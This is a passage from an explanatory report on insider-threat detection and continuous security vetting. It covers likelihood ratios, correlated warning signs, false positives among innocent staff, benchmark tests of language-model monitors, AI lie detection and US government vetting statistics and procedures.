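If 33 per cent of spies and 15 per cent of all staff had a crisis, the likelihood ratio is 33 ÷ 15, or 2.2. Learning that someone had a crisis therefore raises the estimated chance that they are a spy from 1 in 10,000, the base rate in the earlier worked example, to about 1 in 4,500. An employer with 100,000 staff that investigated everyone in a crisis would investigate about 15,000 people to find three of its ten insiders. The other seven would have no recorded crisis, and the lack of one lowers the estimated chance only slightly, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 12,700.

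The ratio of 2.2 could be wrong in either direction. Herbig worked from press reports and court papers, which contain little about the private lives of obscure spies, so she may have missed some crises. If the true share among spies were 60 per cent, the ratio would be 4 and the chance 1 in 2,500. The ratio could also be too high, because her list includes new relationships, house moves and marital discord, which the Biobank question leaves out. The Hong Kong survey counts house moves and changes in relationships, and its 19 per cent would give a ratio of about 1.7. If a third of ordinary staff had some event on Herbig's list, the ratio would be 1 and a crisis would not be evidence of spying. Herbig says that too much data is missing to claim that people in a crisis are more likely to spy.

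Bereavement shows how serious the gaps are. About 20 per cent of the Biobank participants had lost a close relative within two years, which is roughly 5 per cent in six months. Herbig's figure for spies is 3 per cent, even though she also counted the deaths of close friends. Taken literally, these figures would make bereavement a reason to suspect an employee slightly less. Biobank recruited middle-aged and older people, who lose relatives more often, but the main explanation is probably that newspapers seldom mention a death in a spy's family.

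Debt may be a better indicator, since it supplies a motive. In the Hong Kong survey, 6.5 per cent of people said that their finances had worsened in the past year. Herbig's 33 per cent is about 5 times that. The comparison is very rough, since the countries and definitions differ, and it probably overstates the link with debt, because reporters and prosecutors look for money troubles when they explain why someone sold secrets. Even a ratio of 5 gives a chance of only 1 in 2,000.

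The same gap affects the evidence for the critical path. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study in which 92 per cent of insiders had had a bad experience at work, such as a poor review, a stressful environment or a conflict with colleagues, before they gave information to a foreign government. Most people who have held a job for a few years could report something similar. If 70 per cent of ordinary staff could, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.3, which would make such an experience a weak warning sign. Comparison groups of ordinary employees are rare in this field, though the CIA created one after it caught its officer Aldrich Ames spying for Moscow. According to *Psychology of Espionage*, an article in the CIA's journal, the agency surveyed 1,790 randomly chosen employees to establish a baseline of staff attitudes.

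Watching for crises can also be defended as a way to help people, however unlikely they are to be a threat. Herbig recommends that managers notice unusual stress and try to assist, and some researchers have suggested that timely help might have prevented certain cases. This is a good argument for offering support to all 15,000 people in the example, since nearly all of them could use it and none needs to be treated as a suspect, but a poor one for recording them as risks. Awareness alone may also achieve little. Nicholson's supervisors knew about his divorce and worried that a foreign service might exploit it, but he became a spy anyway.

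### One illness, four indicators

A single crisis is weak evidence, so a system may look for several indicators together. Combining them helps when each one adds new information, but can badly mislead when they all have the same cause.

Suppose an employee falls seriously ill. They take irregular leave, sign in from home at night, miss a loan payment and stop writing to colleagues. The system has an indicator for each of these, and each is three times as common among insiders as among everyone else. If the system treats the indicators as independent, it multiplies 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 to get a combined likelihood ratio of 81. The chance that the employee is an insider appears to rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 124, which could easily be enough to start an investigation.

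But all four follow from the illness. Once an analyst knows that the employee is ill, the missed payment and the silence are unsurprising and add no evidence about loyalty. Together, the four are only as strong as the illness alone, which has a likelihood ratio of about 3. The true chance is therefore about 1 in 3,300, and the system's estimate is 27 times too high.

Suppose that 3 per cent of insiders and 1 per cent of other staff have such an illness, that it always produces all four indicators, and that nothing else produces any of them. Among 100,000 staff, about 1,000 innocent people will show all four. A system that assumes the indicators are independent multiplies the four 1 per cent rates together and calculates that only one innocent person in 100 million will. It would therefore treat the combination as practically impossible for an innocent employee.

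Multiplying is correct only if the indicators are independent both among insiders and among everyone else. Real cases usually fall between full independence and a single shared cause. A designer can reduce the error by grouping indicators that tend to occur together and counting each group once. A model could in principle learn these connections from data, but it would need many examples of real insiders, and Herbig's count has only 209.

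An indicator that the illness does not explain keeps its full weight as evidence. If the employee also copied designs from a project they had never worked on, and such copying was 50 times as common among insiders, the combined ratio would be 3 × 50, or 150. The chance that the employee is an insider would then be about 1 in 70. An analyst who knows about the illness should therefore look for indicators it does not explain.

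A points system built on the critical path could easily make the same mistake. Shaw and Sellers count a psychiatric disorder as a predisposition, and signs of one that appear during employment as a concerning behaviour. An employee with depression could collect points under both headings, and under stressors too if the depression led to debt. *Psychology of Espionage* also points out that people with difficult personalities tend to have more crises than average, including lost jobs, so a difficult personality and a crisis are not independent evidence.

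Requiring several kinds of evidence before a system confirms a suspect can greatly reduce false positives. Kausar and colleagues tested this in a simulated organisation with eight malicious insiders. Their basic system wrongly confirmed an average of 33.7 innocent people per run. When they added signals about each person's apparent intentions, the system found insiders more reliably overall, but wrongly confirmed 49.3. When they also required several kinds of evidence, the figure fell to 0.2, although confirmation took longer. However, this result depends on how often unusual but innocent behaviours occur together in the simulation. In a real workforce, one illness can produce unusual sign-ins, file transfers and emails at once, and so satisfy a rule that requires three kinds of evidence.

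### People who do not fit the baseline

Some people look unusual even when nothing has gone wrong. A payroll officer may be the only person who downloads the whole staff list, and does it every quarter. An isolation forest will separate that officer from everyone else almost immediately, because the job is rare. Comparing the officer with a peer group helps little if the group has only two members.

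A system that compares employees with both their team and their own past behaviour can also flag carers and part-time staff. A father who works from six to nine in the morning, looks after a disabled child and signs in again at night departs from his team's pattern every day. These hours are normal for him, but the comparison with his team still raises his score. A part-time employee who covers for a sick colleague may double their usual activity in a week, and then the comparison with their own past causes the alert.

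Baselines also take time to reflect a change in someone's life. Suppose a newly separated mother has to start work at six instead of nine, and the system averages her start times over the last 60 working days. After 20 days at the new hours, the average has moved only to eight, so she still appears two hours early. The difference does not disappear until day 60. If she has a chronic illness with good and bad weeks, the average may never settle. A shorter window would adapt faster, but it would also adapt to a thief who copied slightly more each week. Kausar and colleagues include this kind of insider in their tests, one who makes small changes over days to avoid sudden spikes.

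Family abroad can look like foreign influence. The concern has some basis, since Herbig's 2008 study found that naturalised citizens made up 35 per cent of American spies who began after 1990, up from about 20 per cent before. Cato Institute (2021) counted 1,485 people who spied on US soil between 1990 and 2019, 890 of them foreign-born, but the count covers commercial as well as state espionage and is not limited to vetted employees. If naturalised citizens were 10 per cent of an employer's staff, Herbig's figure would give a likelihood ratio of 3.5 and a chance of about 1 in 2,900. In a translation unit where nearly everyone has relatives abroad, the indicator cannot distinguish one colleague from another. An employee grieving a parent who died overseas may fly out at short notice, phone relatives at night and send money for the funeral, and a system could count each as a separate foreign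 contact.

Past suspicion can make new alerts more likely. The system that Kausar and colleagues built adjusts each user's alert threshold according to trust. If an innocent employee's daily scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is three standard deviations above the average, the employee will set off a false alarm about once in three working years. If an earlier alert leads the system to lower the threshold to two standard deviations, the same behaviour will set off nearly six false alarms a year. Anyone who sees only the number of alerts will think that the employee's behaviour is getting worse. A confirmed violation is real evidence and justifies closer monitoring, but an alert that an analyst has investigated and explained should leave the threshold unchanged.

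### Evidence in a person's favour

Most indicators can only raise a score. *Accounting for Protective Factors in Personnel Vetting and Insider Risk Decision Making* (2024), from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, warns that relying on negative scores alone can produce high false-positive rates, particularly for applicants about whom little is known. It distinguishes two kinds of favourable evidence. A mitigator reduces concern about a particular indicator, as when a debt turns out to be a hospital bill the employee is paying off. A protective factor, such as strong family support, makes bad decisions less likely in general.

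Protective factors have proved hard to measure. MITRE's researchers listed 350, selected 27 that a programme could plausibly observe, and tested three by comparing people's descriptions of themselves with descriptions by relatives, managers or colleagues. Relatives' ratings of empathy matched people's own, but those of managers and colleagues did not. Adaptability failed the test altogether. Colleagues' ratings of life satisfaction matched, but their comments suggested that recent misfortunes had heavily influenced the ratings. A programme that used this measure would take away a divorced employee's protection because of the divorce, counting the same event yet again. The tests also checked only whether other people could see a quality, not whether people who had it were less likely to do harm.

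Debt shows why the details of a case matter more than the presence of an indicator. MITRE's *Behavioral Analysis of Background Investigations (BABI) Study Phases I and II* analysed more than 47,000 US background investigations between 2022 and 2025. Officials told MITRE that adjudicators often cite finances in both favourable and unfavourable decisions. If they cited finances equally often in both, knowing that finances were mentioned would not help predict the outcome. The outcome may depend instead on the type, size and cause of the debt and what the person did about it, and the adjudication rules already allow for debts that people could not avoid. MITRE examined how different kinds of debt affected decisions, but it offers the detailed results only to government vetting offices.

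Nobody had analysed these records systematically before, because investigators had not kept them in a consistent form. Now that MITRE has structured them, an agency could train a model on them, but the model would learn to predict adjudicators' decisions. If adjudicators have been too hard on people with medical debts, the model would be too.

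## Testing an AI tool before use and measuring its errors afterwards

An employer can estimate how often a monitoring tool flags innocent people by running it on old logs before anyone acts on its alerts. The employer doesn't need to know which staff are innocent, because insiders are so rare that counting them as innocent barely changes the result. Suppose an employer with 100,000 staff runs a tool on last year's logs and it flags 2,008 people, 8 of them undiscovered insiders. Counting all 2,008 as innocent gives a false-positive rate of 2.008 per cent, when the true rate is 2.000 per cent.

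The detection rate is much harder to measure, because nobody knows how many insiders the tool missed. The employer can plant cases, for example by asking a security team to copy files the way a thief would, but this tests only the methods the team thought of.

A trial on real staff should use logs from months that the developer did not use to build or adjust the tool, since software often does better on data it has already processed. The employer should also decide beforehand who may see the names of flagged staff, because a list of 2,008 suspects can damage careers even in an experiment. Someone must still be able to act if the trial produces clear evidence of theft.

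The size of a trial limits what it can prove. If a tool flags nobody among n innocent people, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. A trial of 150 innocent people with no false positives therefore supports a claim that the rate is below 2 per cent. In the earlier worked example, the rate had to be 0.008 per cent for half the alerts to be real. Supporting that claim would require a trial of about 37,500 innocent people with no false positives.

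An average false positive rate for the whole workforce can also hide a much higher rate among people in a crisis. An employer could ask for volunteers who have been through a divorce or a bereavement and would let the tool process their logs from that time. The employer would need about 150 volunteers, with none flagged, to show that the rate for this group was also below 2 per cent.

### The OrgForge-IT test

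Few employers release their logs, so most published tests use invented companies. *OrgForge-IT*, a benchmark that Jeffrey Flynt released in March 2026, is unusually useful because it separately counts errors involving innocent staff. A program simulates 51 days at a company and tracks who did what, while language models write only the wording of messages. The simulation produces 2,904 records, 106 of which come from misconduct by three employees. Jordan, who is careless, leaves a password or access key in code. Tasha, who is disgruntled, sends resentful messages, signs in at odd hours and reads other departments' files. Jax, who is malicious, copies company files, compresses them and moves them to a cloud folder over several days, while keeping a neutral tone with colleagues.

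Ten language models each investigated in three stages. A model first read records from before the misconduct began and flagged anyone who looked unusual, so every flag at this stage was a false positive. It then went through the main records a week at a time and selected anyone with at least two warning signs for closer review. Finally, it read the full file on each of those people and judged them innocent, suspicious or a likely threat.

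| Models | Innocent staff flagged on clean data | Employee with the hijacked account | Verdict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2 123B, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.1% | Cleared | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, Mistral Large 675B, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.1% | Blamed | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2.3% | Blamed | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.3% | Blamed | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.3% | Blamed | 0.80 |

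The verdict score is the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision (another name for the positive predictive value) with recall (another name for the detection rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

All ten models flagged both Tasha and Jax, so recall was 1. Eight also flagged one innocent colleague, which lowered their precision to 2/3 and their score to 0.80.

The score covers only final verdicts, so Llama 3.3 70B could tie with DeepSeek v3.2 even though Llama flagged 39 of 48 innocent employees on the clean data and DeepSeek flagged one. In the main test, Llama passed 41 people to the last stage and then cleared 38 of them. Flynt calls this a review system rather than a detection system. The extra work may matter little if software does all the reviewing in private, but if security staff do it, they will have to open files on most of the company.

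On day 19, Jax phoned Chris, the innocent colleague. Seventeen minutes later, someone signed in to Chris's account from a Mac on a home internet connection, using a one-time code. Chris normally signs in with a phone on the company's network, and kept working as usual that day. All ten models connected the strange session with Jax's call. Devstral and Opus attributed it to someone else, but the other eight counted it against Chris. DeepSeek described Chris as a victim of social engineering (tricking people into giving away access) but still gave a verdict of suspicious. Sonnet reached the same verdict despite noting that Chris's other sign-ins that day all came from the usual device.

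### How far to trust the result

A rate of 2.1 per cent here means that one person in 48 was flagged. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates compatible with that result, runs from about 0.05 to 11 per cent. For an employer with 100,000 staff, this could mean anywhere from 50 to 11,000 innocent people flagged. The test is therefore too small to rank the models with low rates, or to show that they are better than Llama 4 Maverick, which flagged three people. It does show that Llama 3.3 70B is far worse, since that model's interval starts at about 67 per cent.

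The "eight out of ten" result for Chris is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all ten models judged the same person in the same incident. The pattern is still plausible. The largest of the three Claude models cleared Chris and the two smaller ones did not, so the stronger models released since March may do better. Someone would have to test them on many different hijacked accounts to find out.

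Some features of the data make detection too easy. The sign-in to Chris's account has a field that links it to the phone call, and every suspicious sign-in has another indicating that no related activity should follow. Real logs rarely contain such fields. The innocent staff also behave more regularly than real staff would, usually signing in one to three times a day from a known device on the company's network. The simulation leaves out disruptions such as bereavement and divorce, so its false-positive rates apply only to people who aren't going through them.

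The main scores leave out Jordan, because a single leaked password could never meet the two-sign rule. The benchmark has a separate scan for such cases, and an employer that requires several signs before it acts would need one too. Flynt also rewrote the instructions in ordinary prose, and Haiku then flagged two innocent people on the clean data instead of one. The difference is too small to prove much, but it is a good reason to repeat the test whenever anyone edits the instructions.

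### Older and newer datasets

For years the standard test has been the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, which simulates the logs of an invented organisation. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (Elbasheer and Akinfaderin, 2025) describes a widely used version with 70 malicious users among 1,000 staff. That proportion is 700 times the base rate in the worked example. The tool in that example was correct for 0.4 per cent of the people it flagged, but in this version of CERT it would be correct for 75 per cent of those it flagged.

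CERT is also not very realistic. In *Chimera*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked five security experts to rate the realism of log entries from 1 to 5, and CERT averaged 1.78. Their own dataset, ChimeraLog, averaged 4.20, almost the same as logs from a competition with human players. To produce it, they had language models play the staff of 20-person organisations in technology, finance and medicine for a month, with 15 types of attack. Detectors that were nearly perfect on CERT scored about 0.83 on ChimeraLog, according to Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat*. A high score on CERT is therefore weak evidence that a detector would work well in a real office.

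However, ChimeraLog does not establish how many innocent people a tool would flag. Yu and colleagues count a false positive each time a detector flags a harmless log entry, and about a fifth of the entries come from attacks. The experts judged entries one at a time, so their ratings provide little evidence about whether a simulated employee's whole month is believable.

Kausar and colleagues also tested their system on CERT, but reported false alarms per day, which is closer to what a security office needs to know. Their full system cut them from 79.72 to 6.32. At that rate, an organisation with 1,000 staff would still have nearly 1,600 false alarms in a working year of 250 days. A rival method raised only 0.42 a day but found almost none of the insiders, so a tool with few false alarms is not necessarily good at detecting threats.

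Newer studies of language models can still leave innocent people out. In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) used a version of CERT with 99 malicious users among 2,000 staff. They took all their harmless samples from the 99 insiders' own logs, just before and after each one's longest burst of wrongdoing. On a second dataset, they excluded the only two users who had done nothing wrong. Because they tested no innocent staff, their results cannot be used to estimate a false-positive rate for them. The design is reasonable for comparing methods of spotting when an insider's behaviour changes, and their method beat an earlier one by 11.4 percentage points.

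Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, found that a detector's scores partly reflected who employees were, as well as what they did. The detector is a language model that learned to predict the daily records of innocent staff, so a day gets a high score if the model predicts it badly. Each record combines the employee's profile, including job details and a simulated personality, with what the employee did that day. When the score covered the whole record, a day from an insider's period of misconduct outscored a normal day 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When Angdembay scored only the lines about behaviour, this rose to 84 per cent, because the profile had been adding noise.

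The profile still had an influence even though it was left out of the score. When Angdembay attached another employee's profile to the same day's behaviour, the model predicted that behaviour less well. A buyer could run a similar test by changing an employee's job or background in the data, keeping the behaviour the same, and checking whether an alert appears or disappears.

### AI lie detection

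Log monitoring at least starts from something that happened, such as a copied file. AI lie detection is meant to infer from a person's eyes, face, voice or words whether they are telling the truth. It has no accepted scientific basis, though the US government has funded research on it.

Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization* describes DCSA's work with EyeDetect, a commercial system. Infrared cameras measure pupil size and eye movements while a person answers questions on a screen, and software turns the measurements into a credibility score. By 2022 the Defense Intelligence Agency was trying the method on staff in specialised training, with mixed results. DCSA's credibility-assessment centre then commissioned a government-owned scoring algorithm from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Congress added $3 million in fiscal 2023,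 and university researchers began field trials. The fiscal 2026 budget documents still included plans to collect field data but listed no new money.

DCSA told Biometric Update that it was evaluating such systems because Congress required it to, and that it would pass the results to decision-makers. Research is a sensible response to an untested claim, and one mixed result need not end it, but a sponsor should say in advance what result would end it. In field trials, researchers usually cannot tell who is lying. They can instruct people to lie in a laboratory, but those people do not have a career at stake. The National Research Council's polygraph study faced much the same difficulty. As of 2025, according to Biometric Update, ODNI's directives did not authorise adjudicators to use eye movements or credibility scores as evidence.

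As of July 2026, the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools that analyse text, voices and faces to estimate trustworthiness, according to declassified slides and earlier official statements described in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026). At the end of September, after questions from Defense News, DCSA said that current research for its "Modernizing Polygraph" project used no generative AI or large language models. It also ruled out facial coding (the analysis of fleeting expressions) and vocal analysis.

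DCSA said in its statement that it would keep monitoring these technologies for possible later use. The statement did not address the other AI models in the slides, which scan speech and writing for signs of deception.

National-security lawyers, scientists and AI auditors told Sternstein that such scanning lacks scientific support and would compound errors. They also warned that it might violate civil liberties in a field where people have few such rights. At the sensitive threshold in the polygraph study, about 16 per cent of innocent people failed. Suppose an agency added a voice test that failed 10 per cent of innocent people, and rejected anyone who failed either test. If the errors were unrelated, it would reject about 24 per cent of innocent people. If it rejected only those who failed both tests, that figure would fall to 1.6 per cent, but more spies would pass.

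### What to record once a tool is in use

A tool that passed its tests can get worse in use, because people change jobs, offices adopt new software and suppliers update their models. To notice this, an employer has to keep records of every alert, including those where the analyst found no problem. Each record should include the version of the tool and its instructions, the data and threshold behind the alert, what the analyst found, and any limits on the person's access while the case was open.

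The record of each alert should have a separate field for the reason it was closed. An employer could log the result of each validity check, such as DCSA's three (identity, threshold and new information), and then whether the event was irrelevant, minor or serious. In one computer-security centre that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite, 49 per cent of alerts correctly matched their rule but had a legitimate business explanation. Better identity checks would not have prevented any of those alerts, and an employer could not learn this from files marked only "closed".

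Auditors should keep the tool's explanation for an alert but be cautious about trusting it. Angdembay tested explanations that pointed to patterns inside a language model. Each test removed a pattern and compared the effect with that of a similar change that left the pattern intact. The result depends on how the auditor defines "similar". In 33 of 34 runs, a modest change to that definition, chosen to be as unfavourable as possible, removed at least 58 per cent of the apparent effect. Random changes of the same size usually made little difference, so an ordinary check would have missed the weakness.

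### Checking people who were not flagged

An employer normally learns the truth only about people it investigates, which can make a biased tool look accurate. Suppose 5 per cent of 1,000 night workers and 5 per cent of 1,000 day workers have broken a minor rule. The tool scores odd hours as a risk, so the security office investigates 400 night workers, finding 20 offenders, and 100 day workers, finding 5. Anyone who compares only the number of offenders will conclude that night workers are four times as likely to break the rule, and a developer who retrains the tool on these results will build that mistake into it. The correct comparison is the rate per investigation, which is 5 per cent in both groups.

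Regularly reviewing a random sample of people the tool did not flag helps to correct this. The employer can mix their files with flagged ones without telling reviewers which are which. If reviewers find a concern in 5 per cent of flagged files and 4 per cent of the others, the flag adds very little information. The checks should be light, because nearly everyone in the sample is innocent and nothing has drawn attention to them.

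Random samples are almost useless for finding missed spies, though. In the worked example, the tool misses 2 spies among the roughly 98,000 people it does not flag. A random sample of 1,000 of those people would have about a 2 per cent chance of including at least one spy. The employer still has to plant test cases to measure how often the tool detects spies, and should repeat these tests after every major update.

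### Comparing groups and retiring indicators

Since nearly everyone is innocent, the share of a group that a tool flags is almost exactly the group's false-positive rate, which makes error rates simple to compare between groups. Suppose the tool flags 4 per cent of staff who care for a relative and 2 per cent of other staff. A higher rate of real insiders among the carers could explain very little of that gap. Even if 1 in 1,000 carers were insiders, ten times the rate among other staff, and the tool caught 80 per cent of insiders, this would account for only about 0.07 of the 2 percentage points.

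An employer needs more data before drawing conclusions about a small group. If the tool flags eight of 200 carers when four would be normal, chance alone would produce at least that many flags about one time in 20. If it flags 80 of 2,000, chance is no longer a believable explanation. Some differences may have an innocent cause, as when payroll staff download more personal data than others, and the employer should then adjust the baseline rather than keep investigating those staff. Records of illness or caring duties are sensitive, so an auditor should hold them separately from the analysts who handle alerts.

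An auditor should consider dropping an indicator that produces many alerts and no confirmed risks. After investigating 1,000 alerts without confirming a risk, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the indicator's alerts are real, provided the investigations would have recognised a real risk. That is worse than the system's average of 0.4 per cent in the worked example. Before dropping the indicator, the auditor can rerun the planted cases without it. If the tool still catches them all, the indicator was probably adding only false alarms. An employer might reasonably keep an indicator that has produced no confirmed risks if it is the only way to notice some very damaging act.

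Exceptions to a rule need the same attention because, as noted earlier, most were still in force after three years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out that someone has to add an exception when the noise becomes unbearable, but removing it later is nobody's job. Leaving exceptions in place can also be risky, since 64 per cent of those that depended on a file's name or location would have let through an attacker with no special privileges who chose a suitable filename. An expiry date, an owner and a written reason would make each exception easier to review.

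### What the US government measures

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that even basic figures on security clearances are often wrong. Its *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 statistics that seven agencies had to supply to ODNI for one quarter of 2024. Of these, 118 were inaccurate and 73 were missing or incomplete, together 63 per cent of the total. Just over half of the inaccurate ones were off by at least 50 per cent. Since fiscal year 2020, DCSA had also been miscalculating how long clearances take, which made the process look faster than it was.

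These were summary statistics for oversight, such as the number of clearance holders at an agency, so the finding does not mean that 63 per cent of personal files contain errors. The auditors checked only whether agencies' totals matched the agencies' own case records, so they could not rule out errors in the files. ODNI objected that it lacks the expertise and infrastructure to conduct audits. GAO replied that any agency collecting data can adapt its methods for checking reliability. In July 2026 GAO was still urging ODNI to act on vetting problems, according to Jamison's *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (2026).

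GAO selected only two statistics for each agency on continuous-vetting alerts: the average time to validate an alert and the average time to remove someone's access after a valid one. Neither measures how often alerts are wrong. A DCSA official quoted by Biometric Update said that the agency now discovers possible problems with Secret clearance holders about seven years sooner than it did under periodic reviews. That is a real benefit, but the figure doesn't show how many of the alerts are false.

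Contractors have been asking DCSA for more data on continuous vetting. In September 2026 a contractors' representative told a federal advisory committee that unresolved alerts were keeping employees out of new positions, as Jamison's *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (2026) reports. DCSA replied that it was still collecting information on how it manages and resolves alerts. The Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, reported that it had handled more than 500,000 alerts in the previous quarter, taking 13 days on average, and had graded 92 per cent of them low risk, 6 per cent medium and 2 per cent high.

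The 92 per cent is not a false-positive rate, because a low-risk alert may accurately report a minor debt, while a high-risk one may concern someone with the same name as a criminal. Alert counts are also hard to compare across agencies, since a department that counts every returned record will report far more than one that counts only records above a threshold. Useful published figures would include how many people had an alert in a year, how many of those alerts concerned the wrong person, and how many ended without a finding against the person. DCSA could begin by publishing the share of alerts that fail the three validity checks its analysts already carry out.

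## Checking an alert before anyone is called a risk

Before an alert can lead to someone being labeled a risk, an analyst has to find out whose record it concerns, whether the record is accurate and what it means. The analyst can do most of this before a manager or colleague hears about the alert. The order of the checks matters because questioning an employee about a debt, for instance, does harm if the debt belongs to someone else.

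### Six steps from alert to assessment

Official rules only outline how to check an alert. ODNI's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2021) requires officials to verify that an alert concerns the right person before deciding whether to investigate. An older version of the US Energy Department's rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Action on derogatory information*, has officials establish that the information is valid and significant, then interview the person. A fuller sequence would have six steps, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources and is least intrusive.

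| Step | What goes wrong if the analyst skips it | Who needs to know about the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm identity | A stranger's arrest or debt enters the employee's file | The analyst |
| Confirm the record at its source | The employee has to answer for a typing error, a dropped charge or a debt already paid | The analyst; the court or lender needs to know only which record to check |
| Look for an earlier report | Someone who was open about a problem appears to have hidden it | The analyst and the security officer who receives such reports |
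| Look for an ordinary explanation | One illness or bereavement counts as several warning signs | The analyst |
| Ask the person | The decision rests on guesses about things the person could easily explain | The person and the interviewer |
| Assess the risk | A true but harmless fact becomes a label | The adjudicator |

A name and a date of birth are not enough to confirm identity. Suppose a state's criminal records include 1,000 men with the same common name, born over a span of 40 years. A cleared employee with that name, born in the same period, would have about a 7 per cent chance of sharing an exact date of birth with at least one of them. ODNI's system also holds Social Security numbers, passport details and earlier addresses, which an analyst can use to distinguish the employee from the man in the criminal record. For an alert from a computer network, the analyst has to find out who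 was using the account. Most of the models in the OrgForge-IT test wrongly blamed Chris for a session on a hijacked account.

Confirming the record at its source matters because much of the data is second-hand. Credit bureaus and commercial data firms copy records from lenders and courts, and a prosecutor may have dropped a charge since the firm made its copy. Vetting systems also introduce errors. After a software release on 22 January 2026, a Pentagon vetting database wrongly showed some people as no longer enrolled in continuous vetting, according to DCSA's *DISS Update* (2026).

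Even rare errors can make up a noticeable share of alerts, because alerts are rare too. In late 2025, continuous vetting produced about 1.13 new alerts a quarter for every 100 people enrolled. If each quarter one enrolled person in 1,000 acquired a false entry serious enough to trigger an alert, about 9 per cent of alerts would be based on a false record.

The usual legal safeguards against such errors are weaker here. Under the U.S. Code, federal agencies that match databases against each other must have a Data Integrity Board, which collects information on how accurate the matched records are. But the law exempts matches that produce background checks for security clearances, as the text reproduced in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Privacy Act* shows. ODNI's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2024) explains that the agency has also exempted its continuous-vetting records from some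 of the rules that let people see and correct their files. An employee may therefore have no chance to correct a false entry until someone asks about it.

Checking the source does not have to delay an urgent case. In the attempted-murder warrant case that officials often cited, DCSA's staff validated the alert first, then immediately told the person's security manager and the police, according to Joint Base San Antonio, a military base in Texas.

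The next step is to see whether the person has already reported the problem. In 2023 a DCSA official explained in *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting* that if the analyst finds a self-report in the system, the matter doesn't go forward as a new alert. But a contractor's security officer may have a report on file that never reached DCSA. Jamison reports that LaToya Coleman of the contractor MANTECH has asked DCSA to involve these officers in resolving alerts. They could find missing reports and help staff collect documents. However, they work for the employer, which also decides who gets the next assignment, so DCSA should tell them only what they need to answer its question.

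A missing report is weak evidence that an employee hid something. ClearanceJobs describes the reporting rules as murky, especially where an agency adds its own requirements. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced personnel security programs* requires agencies to give people adequate notice of what they must report, then wait 120 days before reviewing them. An analyst should therefore find out whether the employee knew about both the event and the duty to report it.

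The analyst can start looking for an ordinary explanation in leave records, because a call to the employee's manager would let the manager know that something was wrong. Since 2024, ODNI's sources have also included periodic surveys of staff and their supervisors. A survey that mentions a death in the family may explain a missed payment the following month. But if a supervisor writes that the employee has seemed distant, the analyst may treat this as a new warning sign when it is caused by the same grief. The explanation also has to fit the dates and amounts, or the analyst will start excusing real problems.

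An analyst who questions someone before confirming identity could frighten an innocent employee and disclose a stranger's arrest. Asking at the start would often be quicker, though, since the person may have the answer at home. When the evidence points to active spying, analysts also have good reason to wait, because a warning would give a spy time to destroy evidence. That reason doesn't apply to an unpaid loan. The DCSA official said that people usually first hear of an alert from their security officer or an investigator, who may ask for an explanation in an interview or electronically.

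How far an alert spreads also depends on how long the record is kept and who can receive it. In 2021, ODNI's system kept the results of its checks only long enough to deliver them to the agency. Under the 2024 notice, it keeps results about enrolled staff for as long as a retention schedule specifies. The 2021 notice already allowed ODNI to share records with another agency that was deciding whether to hire or keep someone. An analyst who closes an alert should record the reason so that the next reader sees it with the alert.

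### The number of alerts

*Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress, reports that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025. They seem to have fallen sharply since then. The official chart has no exact figures, so Jones, in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, measured its bars and estimated a peak of about 125,000 in the summer of 2025, followed by about 50,000 and 53,000 in the next two quarters. The government has not explained the drop.

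The Performance Accountability Council's rate of 1.13 per 100 supports the lower figures. With between 4 and 5 million people enrolled, that is 45,000 to 57,000 alerts a quarter. The council calls these alerts "actionable", which in its charts means that they contain information nobody had previously reported. An actionable alert gives a reviewer new information to check, but it does not confirm that the person is a risk.

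The DCSA official said that only a very low percentage of clearance holders generate an alert. This is true of any one quarter, but if alerts were spread randomly among staff, more than a third would have at least one over ten years. The real share is probably lower, because some people have several.

The backlog of alerts that need a full investigation is growing. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June), the number of pending cases in which DCSA had to resolve an issue raised by continuous vetting tripled from 9,000 to 27,000. The council gives this as one reason DCSA's total number of unfinished investigations grew from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000. New requests from the military and other agencies also contributed.

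The number of alerts affects how well analysts can check each one. About 200 analysts would need three months to check 50,000 alerts at two hours each. If they had to check 125,000 in the same time, they would have about 48 minutes for each. That may be long enough to compare Social Security numbers, but probably not to get an answer from a court.

The number of alerts is likely to grow. About 74 per cent of the vetted federal workforce was enrolled in continuous vetting in early 2026, and the council aims to enrol everyone by September 2028. If the alert rate stayed the same, full enrolment would add about a third to the total. The Pentagon originally expected to finish the computer system for this work in 2019, but now aims for 2027. A third of the agencies that GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted their continuous vetting.

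### A default after a death

The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD 4, set the criteria for assessing risk. The Director of National Intelligence issued them as Security Executive Agent. Their "whole-person" rule requires an adjudicator to consider all reliable information about someone, favourable and unfavourable. It lists nine factors, including how serious and recent the conduct was, whether it was voluntary, what motivated it and how likely it is to happen again.

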